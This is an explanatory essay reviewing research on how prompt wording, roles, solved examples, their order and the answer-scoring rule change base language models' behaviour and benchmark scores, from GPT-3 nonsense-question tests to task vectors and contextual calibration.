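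The growing gap between clean and buggy prompts is weaker evidence than it looks that larger models are better at spotting a careless programmer from small clues. A gap in percentage points can grow just because the larger model solves more problems to begin with. If a small model solves 5% of problems after clean prompts and 4% after buggy ones, and a larger model solves 40% and 32%, the gap grows from one point to eight, yet both models lose a fifth of their successes. The comparison with prompts that contain no solved problems is also hard to interpret, because correct solutions show the expected layout as well as the expected quality.

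A later experiment produced a much larger drop, but probably for other reasons. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the half-written function that the model had to finish. On one set of problems, four code models solved 41.1% to 54.9% when the first half was clean and 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The paper suggests two explanations. The models may have failed to react to the bug and kept to their common completions, which don't work after a faulty first half. Or a model may have recognised the bug and changed its predictions considerably, but still failed to work around it, probably because good code seldom contains examples of this. Neither explanation requires the model to be simulating a careless programmer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the bugs were in other functions, so the model could have ignored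 them without harming its answer. That experiment is therefore much better evidence that the prompt affects the level of skill.

### Nonsense questions

In the summer of 2020, an informal exchange among early users of GPT-3 raised the same issue. Kevin Lacker, a programmer with beta access, asked the model a long list of questions and published the results as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). He used the prompt OpenAI suggested for this purpose, which contains five factual questions, mostly about American presidents and baseball, each followed by its correct answer.

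GPT-3 did well on trivia and many common-sense questions, but it also answered questions that have no answer. It said that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When asked who was president of the United States in 1600 and 1700, before the country existed, it named Queen Elizabeth I and William Penn. Lacker noticed that these were in a sense good guesses, since each had held power over, or had a claim to, part of what later became the United States. He concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or admit ignorance. He also warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically, and that OpenAI's prompt contained no nonsense questions.

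The mixture account suggests that this matters because a document that opens with five sensible questions and five confident answers looks like a quiz or a fact sheet. In such documents, an answer follows every question and hardly anybody replies that the question is silly, so the name of a plausible ruler is a better prediction than an objection.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker on Twitter that GPT-3 isn't trying to be right and that "it's trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". He added an introduction to the prompt that described a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real". He also added two nonsense questions, each answered "yo be real". GPT-3 then rejected questions it had answered before.

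Sabeti followed this up in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. Cammarata told him that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky. Sabeti first looked at the token probabilities for the question about bonks in a quoit. The most likely first token was "yo", at 35.91%, followed by "A", at 17.5%. When he forced the model to start with "A", it answered that a quoit has two bonks. The introduction had made the sceptical answer the most likely one, but a user who sampled at random would still have got some made-up answers.

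Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with more examples, set the temperature to zero and asked 51 questions. GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions. Its one error was giving a formula for the volume of a square. It treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible, and five of its seven errors were on questions nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is.

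The count is slightly generous. When GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works, Sabeti realised that both of the "how" questions in his prompt were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and scored the corrected answer. He also left out of the total eight sensible questions that he had written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" and "How do you spackle a wall?". It seems to have relied partly on individual words from the prompt, but it correctly answered five questions that closely resembled other nonsense in the test, such as how many eyes a chicken has.

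The AI character, which the prompt described as brilliant, also got many simple things wrong, such as agreeing that a bulldozer could fit inside a breadbox and that a person could walk to Mars. Describing a character as brilliant makes a knowledgeable answer more likely only if the model can produce one.

Two years later, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* (2022), a LessWrong post by a user called rictic, used a shorter instruction with the same "yo be real" response. GPT-3 rejected a question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, which doesn't exist, but it also rejected one about the size of the house where Lysander Spooner, a real American writer, grew up. The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) asked it odd but meaningful questions and let it answer,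 say "I don't know" or say "yo be real". It responded "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when asked whether Homer had quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis judged that it did better than chance on a very small sample but wasn't reliable. By then OpenAI had made instruction-tuned models the default in its API, so the 2022 results may not come from a base model.

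With another prompt, GPT-3 told nonsense from sense far more often than chance, so the answers it gave Lacker don't show that it was unable to. The later tests suggest that this ability was patchy, and that giving the model the option to reject questions also makes it reject some good ones.

### How well the account holds up

The mixture formula can't be wrong by itself, because one can write any set of predictions as a weighted sum over sources, even if that means using a single source. The formula is testable only when someone specifies the sources and their weights in advance. Xie and colleagues could do this because they had made the data. Nobody has a list of the sources for GPT-3, and it is tempting to invent a new one after each surprising completion.

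Researchers can still test whether a model updates its predictions as Bayes' rule requires. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes did so in "Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?" (2024). One of their tests uses the fact that a consistent reasoner can't learn anything, on average, from data it has made up. Suppose a model has read the results of 50 tosses of a bent coin and gives heads a probability of 0.6. If it generates the 51st toss from its own prediction and adds the result to the prompt, its estimate for the next toss may go up or down, but the average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, should still be 0.6. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*.

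Falck and his co-authors found that well-known language models violated it, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink as it should when the prompt contained more data. They concluded that learning from a prompt isn't strictly Bayesian.

Xie and colleagues' own results showed signs of this. Two of their networks, with 12 and 16 layers, predicted ordinary text from the artificial data equally well, yet scored 81% and 85% on the prompts. The theory assumes a perfect fit to the training data, so it does not allow for such a difference. Changing only the order of four examples in a prompt also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

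These findings count against using the formula to calculate what a real model will do. They are weaker evidence against the looser claim that a prompt shifts the model towards the kinds of text the prompt resembles. A model could respond to each piece of evidence in the prompt by shifting its predictions in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount, and that would be enough to explain the effect of "TL;DR:".

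A different objection is that "simulator" is only a metaphor. A computer simulates the weather by keeping track of pressure and temperature and working out how they change. It is far from clear that GPT-3 keeps track of anything like a second-grader's parent. It might produce the same output just by having learned which words tend to follow others. Some of the evidence supports this view. For example, GPT-3 rejected sensible questions about rainbows because rainbows had appeared in a nonsense question.

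Some proponents accept part of the objection. Mguni and colleagues describe their split between interpreting a prompt and solving the task as purely conceptual, and do not claim that the network has a separate part for each. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear in what sense such a model has intentions, only that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help. On this reading, the metaphor is useful to the extent that it predicts behaviour. It predicted the effect of the buggy code reasonably well, where one might have expected a competent model to write its best code whatever came before, but it is a poor guide to errors that no human writer would make.

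The prediction about skill often fails for models that have also had post-training, as most models in use today have. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions to three small open-weight reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer). The questions ranged from elementary school to A-level, the exams that English pupils take at about 18. The prompt assigned the model one of six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher.

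The roles hardly affected the scores. Without a role, the models got 89.0%, 91.6% and 85.9% of the questions right. With a role, they averaged 88.4%, 91.5% and 85.3%. On questions above the level of the assigned role, they still got 84.4%, 89.8% and 81.1%. Another language model graded the style and found that it did change to some extent, so a model could sound something like a small child while solving a calculus problem.

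Stricter prompts worked for two of the three models. When instructed to answer "idk" to anything too advanced for the role, Google's Gemma fell from 84.4% to 37.2% accuracy on such questions and Alibaba's Qwen fell from 89.8% to 43.4%, but OLMo only fell from 81.1% to 80.2%. Even so, following a rule about when to decline is different from making a child's mistakes.

OLMo did respond when the researchers gave it guidelines on the role's abilities and also wrote the opening of its response, which recalled the role. Its accuracy on questions above the role's level then fell to 24.9%, about what random guessing gives with four options. However, its accuracy on questions that the role should have been able to answer also fell, from 88.1% to 51.1%. Still, the change came from text at the start of the answer, which the model has to continue much as a base model continues a prompt.

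One explanation is that post-training favours a helpful, accurate assistant so strongly that a sentence about kindergarten can change only the voice of the answers. Another is that the exam questions make the role less plausible, because few texts show a five-year-old sitting a calculus exam. The second explanation would also apply to base models, but Sarapat and colleagues tested none, so their results can't distinguish between the two. The earlier studies they review found that a role prompt can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model, the task and the wording.

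## What examples in a prompt do: identify a task or teach it

A role or a cue such as "TL;DR:" can only bring out something the model can already do. Solved examples might do more, because they also contain information about how to do the task. On most of Brown and colleagues' tests of GPT-3, scores rose with the number of examples in the prompt. One explanation is that GPT-3 learned the tasks from the examples. Another is that it had learned them in pretraining, and the examples only made clear which task the user wanted. Reynolds and McDonell call identifying the task in this way *task location* and argue that it is the main thing examples do. The effect of examples is usually called *in-context learning*, whatever the explanation.

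Brown and colleagues' best evidence for real learning comes from five word-puzzle tasks, which they designed because such puzzles were unlikely to be in the training data. In each task, GPT-3 had to recover ordinary English words. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Puzzle | Example | No solved examples | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted characters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
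| Undo an anagram, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Rotate the letters back into place | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Undo an anagram, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", since it could rarely solve the word puzzles without examples. They couldn't be certain that the training data contained no such puzzles, but the overlaps they inspected were mostly trivial cases like "kayak = kayak".

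By contrast, they thought a model must learn translation in pretraining. Yet examples also improved GPT-3's translation from French into English. Its BLEU score was 21.2 with no examples, 33.7 with one and 39.2 with 64. Sixty-four pairs of sentences fill a page or two, far too little to teach anyone French. A score that rises with the number of examples therefore doesn't show that the examples taught the task.

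### Translating without examples

If examples only identify a task, a clearer prompt with no examples should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation.

They scored the translations with BLEU, the same overlap measure as in the GPT-2 test. It takes the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human translation, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

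BLEU = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4) × length penalty

The penalty applies only when the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The minister will travel to Berlin on Friday" and the machine writes "The minister will go to Berlin on Friday". The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the score is 50, although the translation has nothing wrong with it. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so a system that translates every sentence passably can get the same score as one that translates half of them very well and doesn't attempt the rest.

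Reynolds and McDonell's simplest prompt puts the source phrase between "French:" and "English:". Another, a very short story, opens with "A French phrase is provided:", gives the phrase, and ends with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". They tried both on two GPT-3 models in OpenAI's API, Babbage and the larger Curie, and also reproduced OpenAI's own prompts. API constraints prevented them from using 64 examples, so they used ten.

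| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: … English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: … English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: … English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With Curie, the colon prompt, which used two words, two colons and no examples, did better than ten solved examples in OpenAI's format. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by a tenth of a point. With Babbage, the colon prompt did slightly worse than OpenAI's ten examples, and only the masterful translator prompt did better than them.

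A single example made the colon prompt worse on both models. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that the model often treated the example as part of a continuous story, so its content influenced the next translation. This is a reasonable interpretation of the prompt, because a French sentence, its translation and another French sentence could well be the start of a bilingual text in which the second French sentence continues from the first. Ten unrelated pairs look much more like a list of separate exercises.

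janus, who wrote "Simulators", examined the outputs behind the low scores, and the blogger nost summarises the results in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). When the prompt contained no examples, the model often produced a blank line or more French instead of a poor translation. The experiments seemed to confirm that when it did attempt a translation, it translated about as well as it did with examples. On this account, a score of 18.7 could come from a model that translates at a level of 33 but attempts only a little over half the sentences. The examples then help, as nost puts it, by "informing an already competent translator" that somebody wants a translation.

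Reynolds and McDonell's experiment is still small. Their best score is below the published scores for 64 examples, which were 36.4 for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model and 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model. A long list of examples may have helped in a way that ten did not, but it's hard to be sure because the reproduction didn't match the original. With one example in OpenAI's format, Curie scored 24.1, while OpenAI had reported 31.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the API had changed or that there were settings they didn't know about.

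They also had to infer the models' sizes. They took Curie to have 13 billion parameters and Babbage 6.7 billion, but *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives 6.7 billion for Curie and 1.3 billion for Babbage. Finally, they had time and money for only one task, and nobody could learn that task from ten examples, so it was always likely to favour task location. They report that simple changes of format also improved many of OpenAI's other weak zero-shot prompts, but they give no scores.

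### Random, reversed and made-up labels

Another way to test what examples do is to make them wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this with 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The models ranged from a mid-sized GPT-2 to GPT-3.

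Random labels lowered most scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes were more harmful. When Min and colleagues replaced the example questions with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, most set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to predict the label lost 5 to 16 points. The examples seem to have helped mostly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out, much as task location predicts.

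Random labels are a weak test, however, because about half of them are correct when there are two options. Some of the models also barely beat guessing on many of the data sets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. When Min and colleagues used only incorrect labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple choice, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%.

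Reversing every label is a harsher test, because the examples then consistently contradict what the model learned in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversed labels usually made models significantly worse on tasks where they did better than chance with normal labels. The models must therefore have been using the pairing of questions and answers to some extent.

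*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a paper mostly by Google researchers, measured how closely models follow examples with reversed labels. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and the models' answers were scored against the true labels. On a task with two labels, a model that scored 90% with correctly labelled examples would still score 90% if it ignored the reversed labels, but 10% if it followed them perfectly.

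Small models' accuracy changed little. GPT-3's fell to about the level of guessing but no further, even in the largest version, which suggests that the examples disrupted its usual answers without getting it to adopt the reversed ones. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model with up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. The largest drop, from 90.3% to 22.5%, was in one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, so post-training may have contributed. But post-training doesn't always make a model follow reversed labels more. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM never did worse than guessing, so it followed them less than the base model did.

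Pan and colleagues tried to measure the two effects separately. By *task recognition* they mean that a model identifies the task from the questions and answers in the prompt without using the way they are paired. If x is the new question and y its answer, a model that relies only on recognition satisfies

p(y | x, question–answer pairs) = p(y | x, the questions, the answers)

so shuffling the answers among the questions would make no difference. *Task learning* means using the pairs to learn a connection that the model didn't have before.

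Pan and colleagues isolated recognition by using random labels. They isolated learning by removing all instructions and replacing labels such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, which they reassigned for each prompt. Because 1 could mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next, the mapping could not come from pretraining. They tested GPT-3 and two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification data sets.

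Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, could recognise tasks. It beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled examples, and neither larger models nor more examples improved much on this. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but scores rose steeply with size. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with numbers as with the normal labels. LLaMA did not do quite as well with numbers as with the normal labels. On harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, scores rose more slowly with size.

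How performance changes as examples are added helps show whether they identify a task or teach it. Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight examples, which fits recognition, since a few film reviews are enough to show that the task is about film reviews. Pan and colleagues found that large models given number labels kept improving up to 32 examples, as we would expect if they were learning more from the pairs. These experiments used dozens of examples at most, while newer models can read prompts with hundreds or thousands, which leave much more room for teaching.

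However, a model that can already sort good reviews from bad ones only has to pick up from the prompt that the task is about opinion and which number stands for which opinion. Matching numbers to opinions does count as learning, because the pairing appears only in the prompt, but it is far less than learning to judge a review. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the examples to a concept from pretraining.

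One result in the Google paper is harder to explain this way. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the largest models could perform *linear classification*, sorting lists of numbers into two groups by whether a weighted sum is above or below some threshold. The weights are different for each problem, so the model has to work out at least a rough version of them from the examples. It may well have learned how to look for such patterns in pretraining, but it can't have learned the particular rule then.

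The two abilities don't necessarily develop together. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during pretraining and found that they competed. Models with stronger competition tended to make worse use of examples.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Researchers have also looked for the effect of examples inside the network. A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. If examples identify a task, some hidden state should represent which task it is, and copying that state into another prompt should have the same effect as the examples.

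Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tried this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". To get the task without the answer, they replaced "Corn" with an irrelevant word, "Plum", ran the prompt through the model, and copied the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer. This copy is the *task vector*. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. This second prompt contained no examples, and the vector came from a prompt that didn't mention corn.

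Across 18 simple tasks, including translating single words and naming capital cities, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the vector or the examples, they managed only 10–20%. The models were open and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters.

The vector could override the examples in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained examples of giving the next letter of the alphabet, but Hendel and colleagues inserted a task vector for converting a letter to uppercase. The model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. They also looked up the words in the model's vocabulary closest to each vector. The top ten for translation from French included "English", and the top ten for capital cities included "capital" and "cities", though none of these words was in the prompts. The lists also contained many unrelated entries, such as "Mason" and "Conc".

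Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified which parts of the network carry this information. They tested *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, so that the prompt no longer showed the task properly. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest effect. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a given task is the task's *function vector*.

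On six tasks, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right with no examples and 57.5% after the researchers added the function vector. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly with ten normal examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot performance the vector recovers.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt of the form "When I think of the word …, it usually means", GPT-J almost never continued with the word's opposite. With the antonym vector added, it did so 67.7% of the time, and about half the time even when the prompt called for a synonym.

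These results favour task location for these tasks. The vector for French translation comes from a few pairs of words but works on other words too, so the vocabulary has to come from the rest of the network. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure, not carrying it out. As evidence, they found that a vector had much less effect when they added it in the late layers, where little computation remains.

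Their shuffled examples also help show how far Min and colleagues' result applies. GPT-J scored 39.1% with shuffled answers and 5.5% with no examples, so even badly paired examples helped a lot. But the scoring included only questions that it got right with correct examples, so shuffling lowered its score by about 60 points. Correct pairing matters far more when the task is to produce an antonym or a plural than when the task is to choose "positive" or "negative", because a list of unrelated words doesn't show what to do with the next one.

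Neither group explains how the network builds its vector, and both used short, simple tasks that a model would have met in pretraining. Two papers from 2025 examine the mechanism further. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a model counts as having formed a task vector only if inserting the vector works better than a prompt with no examples and nearly as well as the full set of examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, and notes that task vectors also appear in small networks trained from scratch on artificial data. This last point is a reason not to treat a task vector as proof of recognition, since a compact internal summary of the examples could identify an old task or record a simple new rule.

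### New words and scrambled words

A prompt can give a model new information. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that the narrator had received as a gift from an uncle and loved to play at home. Nobody had used the word in this sense before, so its meaning had to come from the prompt, while the knowledge that people play instruments and get them as presents came from pretraining. GPT-3 did less well with "screeg", a verb for swinging a sword at something. In its sentence, the narrator and someone else "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went out for ice cream.

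Brown and colleagues suggest a spectrum that runs from recognising a familiar task, through recognising it in an unfamiliar format, to learning a skill from nothing. Translation is near the familiar end, and a few dozen examples don't teach it. Choosing between two reversed or made-up labels is further along, and there examples can do more than identify the task, at least for large models. Linear classification is further still. None of these experiments shows a base model learning a complex skill entirely from a prompt.

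It is hard to tell whether examples teach GPT-3 the word puzzles or only identify them. Its very low scores without examples are weaker evidence of learning than Brown and colleagues thought. Its zero-shot translation scores were also low, and a better prompt raised the translation scores of smaller GPT-3 models. Nobody looked for the equivalent of "French: … English:" for rotated letters. Removing stray punctuation from a word may also be a familiar task, since badly scanned documents are full of stray punctuation. On the other hand, GPT-3's score on rotated letters rose from 21.7% with one example to 37.9% with 100, and it is not obvious what was still unclear about the task after the first few.

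The reversed-words puzzle is the most informative of the five. The rule is simple, and 100 examples leave little doubt about what it is, yet GPT-3 got fewer than one in 200 right. One likely reason is that GPT-3 receives text as tokens, not letters, so it would need information about how each token is spelled to reverse a word, and the examples could not supply that.

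## How wording, layout and answer format change the score

Changing the wording around a test's solved examples, their order, the layout or the form of the answer can move a model's score by several points, and sometimes by dozens, even though the task stays the same. These effects have separate causes, and a remedy for one often has no effect on the others.

### Ruling out other continuations

Ambiguity is the most obvious cause. For example, when given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, GPT-3 may continue in French. Reynolds and McDonell describe several fixes that are less reliable than the "French:" and "English:" labels. Starting a new line after the French sentence makes English more likely, but a French passage can run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" helps further because it refers to a single sentence.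 Putting the French in quotation marks also helps, although a French passage can contain quotation marks of its own.

Repairs like these raise the score mainly by getting the model to attempt more of the translations. Reynolds and McDonell therefore suggest that testers report two scores where they can, one for all outputs and one that excludes those that don't attempt the task. If a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, the scores are 45% and 75%. The second score can also be misleading, because the model may have attempted mostly the easy questions.

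Short prompts are still a problem for new base models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. The study looked for tests whose scores rose steadily during training, were well above chance, and ranked the models in a similar order from one checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) to the next. By these standards, prompts with five solved examples were consistently more informative than prompts with none.

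### Leaning towards one answer

A prompt can make the task clear and still favour one of the answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of its prompts labels "Subpar acting." as Negative and "Beautiful film." as Positive, then gives "Amazing." and leaves the label blank. The model's answer is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" it gives the higher probability as the next word.

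Zhao and colleagues found three biases in these probabilities. *Majority-label bias* favours the label that occurs most often in the examples. With only one example, the model often just repeats that example's label, which helps explain why one example can be worse than none. On a test with 14 topics, the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. *Recency bias* favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the same model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. *Common-token bias* favours words that are frequent in the training data. The 14-topic test had equal numbers of each topic, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

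The first two biases also affect answers that the model writes freely. When four solved examples came before a factual question, half of the smaller model's answers repeated one of the example answers, though a repeat was correct for only a quarter of the questions.

Changes to the prompt usually shift all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, the model gave both good and bad reviews a high probability of "Positive", so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 68%, the same probabilities sorted 94% of the reviews correctly, so the model could tell good reviews from bad ones even though the 50% cut-off misclassified many of the bad ones.

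Finding the best cut-off normally takes a supply of labelled reviews. Zhao and colleagues devised a correction that needs none, which they call *contextual calibration*. They replace the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. Without any bias, both labels would get 50%. With the two-example prompt above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". They then score each label for a real review as

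score(label) = p(label | examples, review) / p(label | examples, "N/A")

and choose the label with the higher score. Here is how it works for an invented lukewarm review:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability after the lukewarm review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Second row divided by the first | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The correction changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative". A review with a 70% probability of "Positive" would keep that label, with corrected scores of 1.13 for "Positive" and 0.79 for "Negative". With only two labels, the correction amounts to raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

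Calibration can produce very large gains. On a test of sorting news stories into four topics, with no examples, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 43.9% to 73.9%. It raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score to 63.2%, well above the uncalibrated score of the largest model, which is more than 60 times its size. Dividing by a fixed set of numbers adds no knowledge of the news, so the original scores must have understated how well the models could tell the topics apart. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, calibration lowered the largest model's score with eight examples from 66.2% to 65.5%.

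The correction also depends on the choice of empty text. With one example in the prompt, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty text, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a worse problem in tasks that compare two texts. If the question and the answer are both "N/A", the model may judge that one follows from the other because they are identical. The estimate then includes a real judgement as well as the bias, so dividing by it can introduce a new bias.

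### The order of the examples

Recency bias implies that the order of the examples matters. In a test by Zhao and colleagues with two film reviews as examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first, but 51.3%, close to guessing, when the positive review came first. Recency bias can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would hurt accuracy in both orders, producing too many positive answers in the first and too many negative answers in the second. Perhaps the other biases happened to cancel it in the first order and add to it in the second.

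Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave accuracy above 85% and others about 50%. Most of the failing prompts led the model to give one label far too often, as one would expect from a bias in the label probabilities. Calibration raised accuracy considerably, but the scores for different orders remained far apart.

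An order of examples that worked for one model often failed for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the second largest. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by their scores on GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A tester who compares two models with a single fixed order may therefore be measuring which model the order suits.

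Larger models' accuracy varied less on some tests. When Lu and colleagues changed the order and choice of examples, accuracy on film reviews had a standard deviation of 10.8 points for the largest GPT-2 and 0.6 points for the largest GPT-3. On a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the standard deviation for the largest GPT-3 was still 7.3 points.

More recent measurements show smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested GPT-5 nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each test, they took ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points across orderings of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets of examples. For GPT-5 nano, the standard deviation across orderings was 2.3 points, higher than for most of the open models.

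With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about six. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models, but far too little to reduce a model's score to chance. Part of the change since 2021 may come from the tests, since Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 examples in each prompt and Lu and colleagues mostly used four. On the one news-sorting test that both groups used, the newer models averaged 2.7 points for reordering, while the overall figures in 2021 were 7.3 for the largest GPT-2 and 1.7 for the largest GPT-3.

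### Choosing among listed answers

Multiple-choice tests pose a separate problem because a base model gives some probability to every possible string of text, not just to the options. Researchers often calculate how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as the model's choice.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows how a correct option can lose probability to other wordings of the answer. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but "bathtub" is also a good answer and a much more common word, so it takes up probability that might otherwise have gone to "whirlpool bath". The correct option can then rank below "puddle". Another question asks which country in North America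 has the most people. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

One remedy is to compare an option's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral lead-in that could introduce any answer, such as "the answer is:".

score(option) = p(option | question) / p(option | lead-in)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00005 after the lead-in, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.0004 and 0.000002. The question makes "puddle" 20 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely, so the method chooses "whirlpool bath" even though "puddle" is more probable after the question. It is close to contextual calibration, which also divides by a probability that doesn't depend on the particular question.

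Another common rule scores each option by its average log-probability per token, so that an option doesn't lose merely by being long. Holtzman and colleagues applied all three rules to the largest GPT-3, with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on four of their tests.

| Test | Highest probability | Average per token | Divided by probability after the lead-in |
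|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Within each row, only the scoring rule changes, yet the best and worst results are 9 to 25 points apart. Holtzman and colleagues' own rule did best on most of their tests but came last on ARC Easy and HellaSwag.

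A tester who picked the rule after seeing the results could inflate any model's score. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for multiple-choice testing, fixes the rule for each test in advance. This seems to lower scores only slightly. For six open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, the recommended rule came within 1.4 points of the best one on eight of nine tests, and within 4.7 points on the ninth.

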